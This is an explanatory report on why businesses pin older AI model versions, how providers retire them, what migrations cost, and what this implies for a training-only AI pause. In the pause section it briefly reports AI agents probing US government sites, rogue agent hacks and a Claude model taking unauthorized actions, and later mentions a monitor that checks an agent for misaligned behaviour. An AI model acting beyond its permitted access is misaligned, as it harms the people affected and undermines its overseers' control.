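# How businesses use pinned older AI model versions and what that shows about upgrade dependence

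## Two kinds of dependence on AI models

A business pins an AI model when it builds its software to call one named version of that model until someone changes the code. Many businesses do this with models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and some keep using an old version long after better ones are released.

The use of older versions bears on a dispute in AI policy. Some people who fear advanced AI want developers to pause training stronger models while everyone keeps using the existing ones. How much a pause would hurt a business depends partly on whether it relies on the model it has or on the arrival of better ones. A firm that runs on an old version might lose very little, but it could also be counting on an eventual upgrade.

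### Training a model and running it

These models are neural networks, programs that pass an input through layers of simple connected units to produce an output. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights hold what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers produce the weights through training. In pre-training, a developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. It needs less computing power but much more human labour. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions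 of dollars.

Running a finished model on new input is called inference. Each run uses chips and electricity but, unlike training, doesn't change the model's weights. A developer can therefore stop training and continue inference for as long as it has the hardware and the customers, and a two-year-old model will process an invoice much as it did when it was new.

The provider of a leading closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells businesses access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The business's program sends the name of a model, instructions and the material to work on. The provider runs the model and sends back the output. The Safety Report gives the example of a company that designs a customer-service chatbot powered by another company's model. The business builds the rest of the system, such as checks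 on the output and links to its databases, and adjusts it until it works with that particular model.

The provider also decides which versions, usually dated snapshots, to keep selling and when to retire each one. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download their weights and run them on their own or rented machines, and the developer cannot recall them.

### What a training-only pause would stop

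A training-only pause halts the training of AI models stronger than today's, but companies still sell existing models and customers still use them, including through the API.

The first prominent proposal of this kind was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It appeared in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all AI labs to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with a government moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. They wanted AI development to continue, but with research redirected towards making existing systems more accurate, safe and reliable. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling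 for a Pause* (2023), published nine days later, the institute's staff added that the call did not imply a ban on using systems already on the market. A company running GPT-4 through the API would therefore have seen no change when the pause began.

The institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for how powerful a model is, so that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. That measure fits less well now than it did in 2023. According to the Safety Report, earlier gains came largely from bigger pre-training runs, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing power when they are used. A pause that capped only the size of pre-training runs would therefore let some improvements reach customers. A pause on training any stronger model, by whatever method, would also block improvements from post-training,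 though customers could still buy more computation per question from the models they had. Developers could presumably also keep making cheaper models by distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and cannot by itself surpass the best existing model.

A pause would also take time to affect customers. Models that finished training before it could still go on sale, so customers might see another upgrade or two before new releases stopped. *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, reports that hardly anyone there would defend a six-month pause, partly because most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. The pace has changed since then, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described a delay of at least six weeks to his company Anthropic's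 next pre-training run as "very substantial".

"Pacing the Frontier", the recent letter that people most often mention alongside the 2023 one, was published on July 28, 2026. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. It asks the US government to support international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. Unlike the 2023 letter, it does not call for an immediate halt. It names no model or time period and does not ask for any existing model to be taken off the market. The blogger thezvi, who reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reads it as a request to prepare mechanisms for later coordination. If governments built and used those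 mechanisms, one possible result would be a pause that applied only to training.

No government has imposed a pause on AI training. In September 2026 President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Individual companies have paused for short periods. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that OpenAI's first pause that summer lasted two weeks and Anthropic's lasted several. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic's pause covered only the higher-risk environments in which it was training unreleased models by trial and error, along with some security testing. OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in late September.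 The summer pauses were too short and too partial to show much about what customers would lose in a long, general one.

People often confuse a training-only pause with other halts that would affect businesses quite differently. One is a halt to releases, under which developers could keep training models but not sell them. The institute noted that, in the same week as the 2023 letter, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. Customers would feel a release halt sooner than a training pause, since it would also block models already awaiting release. They would also recover from it sooner, because finished models could go on sale the day it ended, whereas after a training pause developers would still have the training to do. The 2023 letter called only for a halt to training, but Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer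 scientist whom the institute consulted on the drafting, described it as a pause on the "development and release of still more powerful models" in remarks that the World Economic Forum published.

A service shutdown is a separate problem, as a case from 2026 shows. Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using them, on national security grounds. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user until July 1. Its older models were not affected, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. A firm pinned to an older version of Claude would therefore have lost nothing, while one that had moved to Fable 5 in its first three days would have had to move back.

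Some proposals would pause more than training. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to pause all AI research and development as soon as possible, which on a plain reading would include work that the 2023 signatories wanted to encourage. But even a long halt could leave present services alone. PauseAI wants to ban more powerful general systems until developers can build them in a provably safe way, and says that almost all existing AI would stay legal.

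### Losing a model and losing its successor

A hypothetical firm handles car insurance claims for insurers. It receives about 2,000 claims a day, many of them scans with a garage's estimate attached. Its software sends each claim to a two-year-old model, along with instructions that staff have revised many times. The model returns the policy number, the accident date, a list of the damage and the sum claimed. Simple rules check these against the insurer's records, and about one claim in twenty goes to a person.

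If the provider withdraws the model, the firm's requests fail the next morning and 2,000 claims sit in a queue. The harm depends on what other models are available. If there is a newer one, the firm has to move its software over and test it, perhaps in a hurry, and its loss is the cost of the move plus whatever goes wrong on the way. If no provider offers a comparable model, the firm has to go back to hiring people to type. Dependence on existing models is the loss a user would suffer if providers withdrew the models now in service, so it is measured by this second, harsher case. A firm can depend heavily on having some model of roughly this quality while depending only a little on this particular one.

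Upgrade dependence is the loss a user would suffer if current models stayed in service but no better ones arrived. In that case, the firm's claims would go through the next day as before, with one in twenty still going to a person. The loss would build up slowly. The model would keep misreading handwriting that a better one might have read, and its error rate would never get low enough for the firm to let software settle small claims without a human check, as it had hoped. This loss is much harder to observe than a queue of unread claims because it depends on a comparison with models that nobody has built.

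The age of the firm's model complicates the second case, because models with two years of further improvement are already on sale and a training-only pause would not remove them. If today's best model can read the handwriting, the firm can still switch to it during a pause. It has upgrade dependence only when it wants something that no existing model can do. Customers can also leave a provider that stops training while others continue, and Nolan describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying not to slow so far that customers defect to a more capable rival. If a pause bound every developer, customers would have no such rival to switch to, and the claims firm's competitors would be limited to the same models as the firm.

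Pinning seems to support the case for a training-only pause, provided that firms pin because they have little use for anything better. The claims firm could switch to a better model this week and doesn't, so it probably wouldn't much miss improvements that nobody has made yet. It evidently wants the old version to keep working, and a training-only pause leaves that version in service, at least until the provider retires it for other reasons. If most business use looks like this, the harm to businesses from a pause would fall mainly on a smaller group of users who need the newest models, and a policymaker could weigh it on that basis. But the firm might instead want the better model and be putting off the work of moving to it, in which case this inference would fail.

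Other users, by contrast, take up new models quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, attributed this to the strain that use of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, put on the company's computing capacity. Heavy use so soon after a launch suggests that many people want the upgrade, and a pause would deny them the next one. This is weaker evidence about businesses, because a subscriber to a chat service can try a new model without rebuilding any software. The strain may also reflect how much computing each request takes, as well as how many people are using the model. Both kinds of behaviour can also occur in one company. The claims firm may keep its two-year-old model for reading forms while its programmers switch to the newest coding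 model in the week it comes out. In that case, the pinned version is evidence about the reading of claims but offers little evidence of what the rest of the firm would miss.

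## How pinning works and when it ends

The claims firm's software names a model in every request it sends. If the firm has pinned its model, the request includes a line such as `"model": "gpt-4o-2024-08-06"`, which names the snapshot of GPT-4o that OpenAI dated August 6, 2024. Otherwise the line may read `"model": "gpt-4o"`, an alias, and OpenAI's servers look up which snapshot the alias currently stands for. To switch from the alias to the pinned snapshot, the firm only has to add the date to the model name.

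### What a new release changes

When OpenAI releases a new version, the request with the date still goes to the August snapshot, while the request with the alias goes to whichever snapshot OpenAI chooses. OpenAI first pointed `gpt-4o` at a snapshot from May 2024 and later moved it to the August one, so every program that used the alias changed models without anyone editing it. OpenAI did not move the alias when it released a third snapshot in November 2024. A developer's list in *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, still matches `gpt-4o` to the August version, so the pinned and unpinned requests were then reaching the same model.

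Aliases like this one also stay within one generation of models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the alias `gpt-5.6` points to GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three variants released in July 2026. When GPT-6 Sol came out in September, developers had to request it by its own name. The exception is `chat-latest`, which points to whatever model ChatGPT is using. OpenAI replaced the model behind that alias in June, August and October 2026, and it recommends other models for business software.

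Microsoft's Azure cloud, which also sells OpenAI's models, offers pinning as a setting. The customer creates a deployment, a private copy of the service tied to one model version, and chooses when it upgrades. It can upgrade as soon as there is a new default version, only when the current version retires, or never, in which case it stops working at retirement. On March 31, 2026, Microsoft retired two GPT-4o versions for Standard deployments and moved the deployments using them to GPT-5.1. Customers who rent reserved capacity have to upgrade their deployments themselves.

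Waiting for the automatic upgrade avoids an outage, but it can leave a business running a model it hasn't tested. That might be worse for the claims firm, because somebody would notice a queue of failed requests, while a new model that writes dates with the day before the month could put wrong accident dates into the insurer's records unnoticed for a week.

### What can still change under a pinned name

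In the spring of 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 had got worse. Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI replied that the models in the API were "static" and did not change without notice. The programmer Simon Willison recorded the reply on his blog and pointed out that it did not mention ChatGPT, which he suspected changed much more often (Willison, 2023).

In July 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou of Stanford and Berkeley, compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from about 98% to about 2%, and the share of its programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took the paper as proof that the model had declined.

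The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor soon objected that every number in the test was prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't, so the drop in score reflected a change in the model's usual answer. When Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, the drop was smaller, from 84% to 51%. In the programming test, the June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks, which the test counted as a failure even when the code inside was correct.

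The study compared two different snapshots, so it did not contradict Kilpatrick, but it shows why a business might pin a model. Software that automatically ran GPT-4's code could have broken when the alias moved to the June version, even if the code inside the marks was good. It would have kept working if it had named the March snapshot.

Pinning freezes a model's weights but not the other software that processes each request. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in image encoding that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding pictures. The model names did not change, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their tests. A firm that had rewritten its instructions to work around the bug might have had to rewrite them again.

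Safety systems can also run outside the model's weights. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs a separate monitor that checks for misaligned behaviour during some agent work and can stop a conversation for review. A provider could tighten such a monitor without issuing a new snapshot, so a request that succeeded one day might fail the next.

A provider can also shut down or change the interface that a business uses to reach a pinned model. OpenAI shut down its Assistants API, an older interface for building applications on its models, on August 26, 2026, and customers had to rebuild software that used it even if their model was still in service. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed three settings from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, and requests that include them now return an error. Earlier API versions still accept the settings for models older than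 Claude 4.7, so a business may have to pin the API version as well as the model.

One of those settings was temperature, which controls how random the output is. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the serving software usually draws one at random using those probabilities. The same snapshot can therefore give two different answers about the same invoice. At a low temperature, the software picks the most likely token almost every time, although tiny rounding differences between runs can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept custom temperatures either, so businesses that move to the newest models may lose a setting they used to keep output consistent.

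Open-weight models also vary because many companies host the same one. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured these hosts in the last quarter of 2025 through AI Ping, a service that passes requests on to competing hosts. Of 29 hosts, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Prices for popular models mostly stayed within 5% of the developer's own, but speed and maximum input length differed much more. Some hosts were slow on fewer than 0.3% of requests and others on nearly 5%, though the study did not publish its threshold for a slow request. Some hosts returned an empty reply when a request failed but reported success. A business that switched hosts while keeping the same model name could find that its longest documents exceeded the new host's input limit, or that its software mistook a failure for a blank answer.

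The study did not test whether the hosts' answers were equally good. Hosts sometimes store the weights at lower precision to save memory, or add their own instructions and filters. Li and colleagues caution that two hosts may not run identical weights even if they list the model under the same name. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping's operator, which benefits if customers believe that hosts differ, and they disclose this conflict.

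### How long a pinned version lasts

Pinning to a provider's model ends when the provider retires the snapshot, and using an alias doesn't prevent this. On December 11, 2026, OpenAI will shut down both the alias `gpt-5` and the snapshot it points to, `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. Azure offers an automatic move to a successor, but with the other large providers, a request to a retired model normally fails.

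The providers differ more in how much warning they give. For some stable models, Google lists the earliest date it might retire them. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on June 17, 2025, for instance, and promised to keep it until at least October 16, 2026. A commenter in a Hacker News thread started by mijoharas quotes Google's developer documentation as promising "advance notice" of the exact date, without saying how much. For preview models, which providers release for early testing, a reply to Vu_Thanh_Tung in the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle* puts the minimum notice at two weeks.

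| Provider | Notice for standard models | Notice for preview models | When the model retires |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months; 3 for specialised variants | Sometimes only about 2 weeks | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for public releases | No separate minimum | Requests fail |
| Google | Earliest date for some models; exact date later | At least 2 weeks | Requests typically fail |
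| Microsoft (Azure) | Date set at launch, usually 18 months ahead; reminder at least 60 days before | At least 30 days | Standard deployments upgrade unless the customer opts out |

Azure customers know a model's retirement date from the day it goes on sale, which can give them more warning than even OpenAI's six months' notice. Anthropic also tells customers early on how long a model will last at a minimum, typically a year from release. In 2025 it gave six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, but every notice since December 2025 has run for 60 to 62 days, close to its 60-day notice period. OpenAI and Microsoft reserve the right to retire a model faster over safety or compliance problems.

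OpenAI also seems to be retiring its snapshots sooner. The following table shows the time from the date in each snapshot's name to its shutdown. The GPT-4 figures come from an August 2026 edition of OpenAI's shutdown list, *Deprecations*, and the rest come from the current edition.

| Snapshot | Notice given | Shutdown | Approximate lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 (June 2023) | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | 40 months |
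| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 21 months |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
| gpt-5.4-nano-2026-03-17 | October 1, 2026 | April 1, 2027 | 12 months |

Part of this decline is an illusion, because any recent model that already has a shutdown date must be short-lived, while recent models that will last longer are not on the list yet. GPT-5.2, for example, is three months older than GPT-5.4 nano and has no shutdown date. Still, the flagship GPT-5 will be available for little more than half as long as GPT-4o. A business that spends four months testing a model before using it would get about two years of use from the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o and one year from GPT-5.

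OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on October 14, 2026, exactly three months before the shutdown. Its stated minimum for generally available models is six months, and that rule was already in place in August. A three-month minimum applies to image models and specialised variants, such as those for programming or deep research, but none of these four appears to be one. The policy also has an exception for safety or compliance, but OpenAI gave no such reason beside the dates and does not appear to have explained them elsewhere. It had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but OpenAI (2026) said then that nothing was changing in the API "at this time". For GPT-5, it gave exactly six months' notice. A business that planned around the stated minimum had three months to move off the four models instead of six.

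A model's retirement date can also depend on who sells it. As of June 2026, Microsoft planned to keep GPT-5 on Azure until February 6, 2027, eight weeks longer than OpenAI, but to drop the last GPT-4o versions on October 1, 2026, more than three months before OpenAI. It listed GPT-5.2 and several later models for only about 12 months instead of the usual 18. *Scheduled for Retirement*, from T-Systems, a German company that resells AI services, gives November 30, 2026 as the last day for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic will keep until at least July 24, 2027. Dates may also differ between Google's own services. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, written by a customer, reports an October 2026 date for that model in one service and none in the other.

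Customers with fine-tuned models have more to lose. A fine-tuned model is a copy that the customer has trained further on its own examples, such as a few thousand correctly processed claims. At OpenAI, it shuts down along with the model it came from. OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service, and from January 6, 2027, even active users won't be able to start new jobs. A firm with a fine-tuned GPT-4o will lose the ability to fine-tune a replacement there eight days before its current model shuts down. Azure customers get more time, as Microsoft's June schedule kept fine-tuned versions of the August 2024 GPT-4o running until October 1, 2027, a year after the original was due to shut down.

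Some customers can keep using a model after its shutdown date. OpenAI lets developers rent dedicated capacity (machines reserved for one customer) "in some cases" and sends them to its sales team for terms. Oracle, which also rents out dedicated capacity, invites customers who need a model past its date to file a support request, according to its *Model Retirement Dates (Dedicated Mode)*. Microsoft refuses all extensions. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired the model in January 2026 but still offers it through the API on request. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its public models, but not to keep serving them all.

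### Keeping the weights

A business that downloads an open-weight model can pin it permanently, since nobody can recall the weights. It can also freeze the serving software and choose its own filters, which removes most of the variation that a pinned API model still has.

A business that rents an open-weight model from a cloud company can still lose access to it there. In June 2026 Microsoft was about to retire several versions of Meta's Llama and of DeepSeek from Azure. Their weights remained available, so a customer could move to another host or run the model itself. A business that has built its software around GPT-4o doesn't have those options, because OpenAI never released that model's weights. It would first have to switch to a different model.

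Self-hosting replaces a fee per request with a fixed cost. Llama 3.2 90B Vision, one of the models on Microsoft's list, can read scans and has about 90 billion weights. At the usual two bytes each, the weights take up 180 gigabytes, so the claims firm would need at least three chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, three would cost $144 a day. If each of the firm's 2,000 daily claims uses 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, the same work would cost about 90 cents a day at the September list price of GPT-6 Luna, the replacement that OpenAI recommends for GPT-4o.

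The rent and token counts are assumptions, and the firm could bring the cost well below $144. It could rent the chips for an hour or two each night and process the day's claims in one batch, or compress the weights to fit on fewer chips at some risk to accuracy. A large company that keeps its chips busy all day would spread the cost over far more requests. But someone also has to maintain the servers, install security updates and get the old model running on new hardware when the original hardware wears out. For a small firm, that person's time may well cost more than the chips.

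### Why providers retire models

Providers retire old models largely to free up capacity. A model has to be in the memory of a set of chips to run, and while it is there those chips can't do much for other models. A popular model keeps its chips busy, but an old one with a few hundred remaining customers still needs at least one full set, which may be idle most of the night. Anthropic would like to keep every model available, but it says that the cost "scales roughly linearly with each model we serve". It says in its deprecation policy that it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases".

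OpenAI has given other reasons for retiring models. In September 2025 it said the models it was retiring had "declining usage", and in April 2026 it said it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. In ChatGPT it retires older models to focus its own efforts, according to OpenAI's *What to expect when models change*. Databricks, a data company that hosts other developers' models, considers how popular a model is, how much business software relies on it and whether there is a suitable replacement.

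Shortly after OpenAI released a successor to its small model o3-mini, Ted Sanders of OpenAI said the company did not want to force developers to swap models every few months, but that retiring o3-mini might make sense if most of them moved happily (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI kept o3-mini for another 18 months, until October 2026.

Most of these reasons depend on developers releasing newer models. Under a pause that stopped only training, developers would no longer need to free up chips for new and stronger models once they had released the ones already trained. They might have chips to spare if they moved some from training to serving customers. Customers would also have less reason to leave the best existing models, because there would be nothing better to switch to.

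Older models would be less certain to stay available during a pause. GPT-4o already has a cheaper replacement on sale, so OpenAI could retire it for the same reasons as now. If demand for the best models kept growing, providers would have a reason to move chips away from the least-used ones. New distilled models could also replace older ones of similar ability. Providers would still retire models over safety or compliance, and might do so more often if a pause came with stricter rules. A firm pinned to a two-year-old snapshot could therefore still be forced to migrate during a pause, with the testing and repairs that involves.

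Written retirement rules differ in whether they depend on a replacement model. For some models on dedicated capacity, Oracle sets retirement at least six months after the first replacement comes out, so without a replacement the countdown would never start. Azure's countdown starts when a model launches. In June 2026 Microsoft listed GPT-5.5, then two months old, for retirement on April 23, 2027. Under its current policy, Microsoft would retire the model then even if nobody had trained a better one.

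## Why changing versions is costly

The claims firm could switch to a newer model by changing one name in its software. It would then have to check that the software still works, repair whatever doesn't, and accept some risk that it has missed something. The checks and repairs can take weeks, even when the new model is better at almost everything.

### How a better model breaks working software

A prompt is the set of instructions that a program sends to a model, and developers mostly write prompts by trial and error. They run a prompt, look at the mistakes and add a line to prevent them. After a year of this, the prompt is full of small corrections for one model's errors. It also leaves out anything that model happened to do without an instruction.

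Tursio's software lets employees question business databases in plain English by asking a model to turn each question into database operations such as filtering and sorting. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's attempt to move from GPT-4-32k, the model it had started with in 2023. When asked about a trend "over time", GPT-4.1 left out the sorting step that the older model had added without being told to. This happened because OpenAI had trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more closely, which it considered an improvement. OpenAI's prompting guide warned that the model would infer fewer unstated rules.

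OpenAI still gives similar warnings. In its guide to GPT-5.5, quoted by Willison (2026), it describes the model as "not a drop-in replacement" for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 and recommends starting again from a short prompt instead of keeping every old instruction.

Changing versions can also cause failures when software needs the model's output in an exact format. If a model writes "48213 (partly illegible)" where the claims firm's software expects a policy number, a person would understand it, but the software might reject the claim. Tursio had this problem with GPT-4.5-preview, which sometimes added remarks such as "could not find" that the company's program couldn't read. Some developers prevent this by forcing the model to reply through a form with fixed fields. Claude Fable 5 allowed that, but Fable 5.1 returns an error. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* suggests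 telling the model in the prompt to use the form and turning on a setting that makes it keep to the form's fields.

A new version can also change a default setting without causing an error, and the firm may notice only when its bill rises. Recent OpenAI models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol*, requests that left this setting out commonly got no reasoning with GPT-5.4 but get a medium amount with GPT-5.6. The same request can therefore become slower and more expensive.

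Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* has a similar example. A line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped Fable 5.1 from reasoning first, but it doesn't stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. Reasoning counts towards the output limit, so a request with a low limit can end before the model writes any of its answer. Anthropic calls this migration "mostly drop-in", and for many customers it probably is, but the guide lists four other changes that can break a customer's code.

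Some changes help one customer and hurt another. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* explains that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made an assumption. A programmer at a desk may well prefer that. The claims firm's software runs overnight, when nobody is there to answer, so any claim that prompted a question would go unprocessed. OpenAI supplies wording that makes the model ask less often, but the firm first has to discover that it needs this wording.

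### Tests without a single right answer

Software engineers usually catch this sort of breakage with regression testing. They keep a set of cases with known correct results, run all of them after every change, and hold back the release if one fails.

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, showed why holding back a release over one failed test case works badly for language models. They took five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023, treated each pair as a possible upgrade, and had the models label online comments as toxic or not, using four different prompts. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and upgrade. Even when accuracy rose, the newer model nearly always mislabelled at least one comment that the older one had labelled correctly, so a firm that followed this rule would almost never upgrade.

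They suggested testing groups of similar cases instead, and counting a failure only when a group's accuracy falls by more than a set amount. Grouping matters because regressions tend to cluster. In one of their two collections, 90% of the regressions were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the collection. The effect of an update also depends on the prompt. On the other collection, one update to GPT-3.5 lowered accuracy by 9.6 points with the simplest prompt but improved results with a prompt that included two worked examples. A firm that compares two models with only its old prompt may partly be measuring how well that prompt suits the old model.

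Classifying a comment as toxic has a yes-or-no answer, but many business tasks, such as answering a customer's question, have dozens of acceptable results, so the results need grading. People are slow at this, and automatic graders make mistakes. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports how often automatic graders erred at Verint, which sells software for customer-service centres. Three assessors graded 146 answers by hand, and the company compared their verdicts with those of several automatic graders. On Verint's own test questions, the best grader passed about 90% of the correct answers but also about 37% of the wrong ones.

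Verint corrected for this with Bayes' theorem. If right and wrong answers are equally common before grading, the chance that an answer the grader passed is right is 0.905 / (0.905 + 0.375), or about 71%. For an answer the grader failed, it is about 13%. Because only a small number of answers were hand-graded, Casey and colleagues repeated the calculation many times with slightly different error rates, which gave a range for the difference between any two models. Starting from equal odds pulls the models' estimated scores closer together, so the real differences may be larger.

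### Gains and losses in the same upgrade

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, made a much larger comparison of recent OpenAI models. They studied the upgrades from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and directly from GPT-5.4 to Sol. Their 900 test items came from public benchmarks and included 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and 300 prompts that test whether a model follows precise instructions. They sent each item to each model 50 times between July 30 and August 13, 2026, for a total of 135,000 responses. To switch models, they changed only the name in the request, much as a business would if it simply swapped versions.

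With 50 runs, they could estimate how often each model gets a particular item right. They called an item reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was too large to put down to chance. To test for chance, they used Fisher's exact test, adjusted to keep false findings to about 5% of all findings. An item that went from 45 correct runs out of 50 to 30 would count as reliably worse, while one that went from 45 to 40 would not.

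| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
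| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade made some items reliably better and others reliably worse on all three tests. To check whether chance could explain this, Xu and Wu shuffled the results between the two models 1,000 times and applied the same conditions. In at least 95% of the shuffles, no item met them.

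On the 300 instruction prompts, for example, moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the average score from 62.8% to 64.6% (1.9 points before rounding). GPT-5.5 did reliably better on 34 prompts, reliably worse on 25 and about the same on 167. Results for the other 74 were inconclusive. The average is a reasonable guide for someone who uses a model for hundreds of different things, but the claims firm sends essentially one prompt, 2,000 times a day. If that prompt resembles one of the 25, the upgrade makes the firm's service worse even though the average score rose.

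The effect of the later move from GPT-5.5 to Sol depends on what formatting a firm's software will accept. Sol scored 3.9 points lower on the benchmark under strict scoring, but only 0.04 lower under loose scoring, which ignores small differences in formatting. Out of 15,000 responses from each model, the number that failed on formatting alone rose from 771 to 1,352. People reading the responses would hardly have noticed a decline, but a program that needs the exact format would have rejected more of them.

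Testing each case once would have missed most of the reliable regressions. When Xu and Wu picked one random run per model for each item, only 87 of the 202 changed from right to wrong. Another 88 items also changed from right to wrong but were not reliably worse, so about half of the apparent regressions would have been false or at least unproven.

Repeating tests is cheap for a task like reading claims. At the GPT-6 Luna price used earlier, running 200 sample claims 50 times on each of two models would cost about $9. The larger expense is paying someone to work out the correct result for each of the 200 claims.

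These percentages are probably too high for routine business work. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks that the models sometimes fail, since an item every model always gets right can't reveal a change. A firm that extracts dates from clearly printed invoices should see far fewer regressions. Xu and Wu also tested only one company's models, and none of their items came from a business. Their results are good evidence that a higher average can hide regressions, but a particular firm could see a very different share of its work get worse.

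### A migration step by step

A careful migration begins with a list of everything that depends on the old model. OpenAI tells coding agents to check configuration files, price tables, time limits, tests and any program that reads the output, as well as the model's name in the code. The claims firm might finish this in a morning. Verint has more than a dozen products that use language models, and it says that retiring a model affects every product built on it.

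The business then needs a test set. Tursio already had one, and its old prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. That comparison favours the old model, because the developers had spent two years adjusting the prompts until it passed. To prepare for later model changes, Tripathi and colleagues wrote 110 questions based on customers' real ones, sorted them into three levels of difficulty, and included some that newer models had already failed. People still had to check that the questions made sense.

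If several models could replace the old one, the firm also has to choose among them. Verint had to do this when Claude 3 Haiku approached retirement. The model was answering questions in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions. Casey and colleagues set out six steps for choosing a replacement:

1. Keep only models that pass the company's internal vetting and cost limits.
2. Drop any that can't produce the required output format.
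3. Compare how often the rest answer correctly and how often they decline to answer.
4. Drop any that are less accurate, much slower or much more likely to decline.
5. Check the style of the answers, and change the prompt if necessary.
6. Choose a model, or a combination, that covers every region and type of input.

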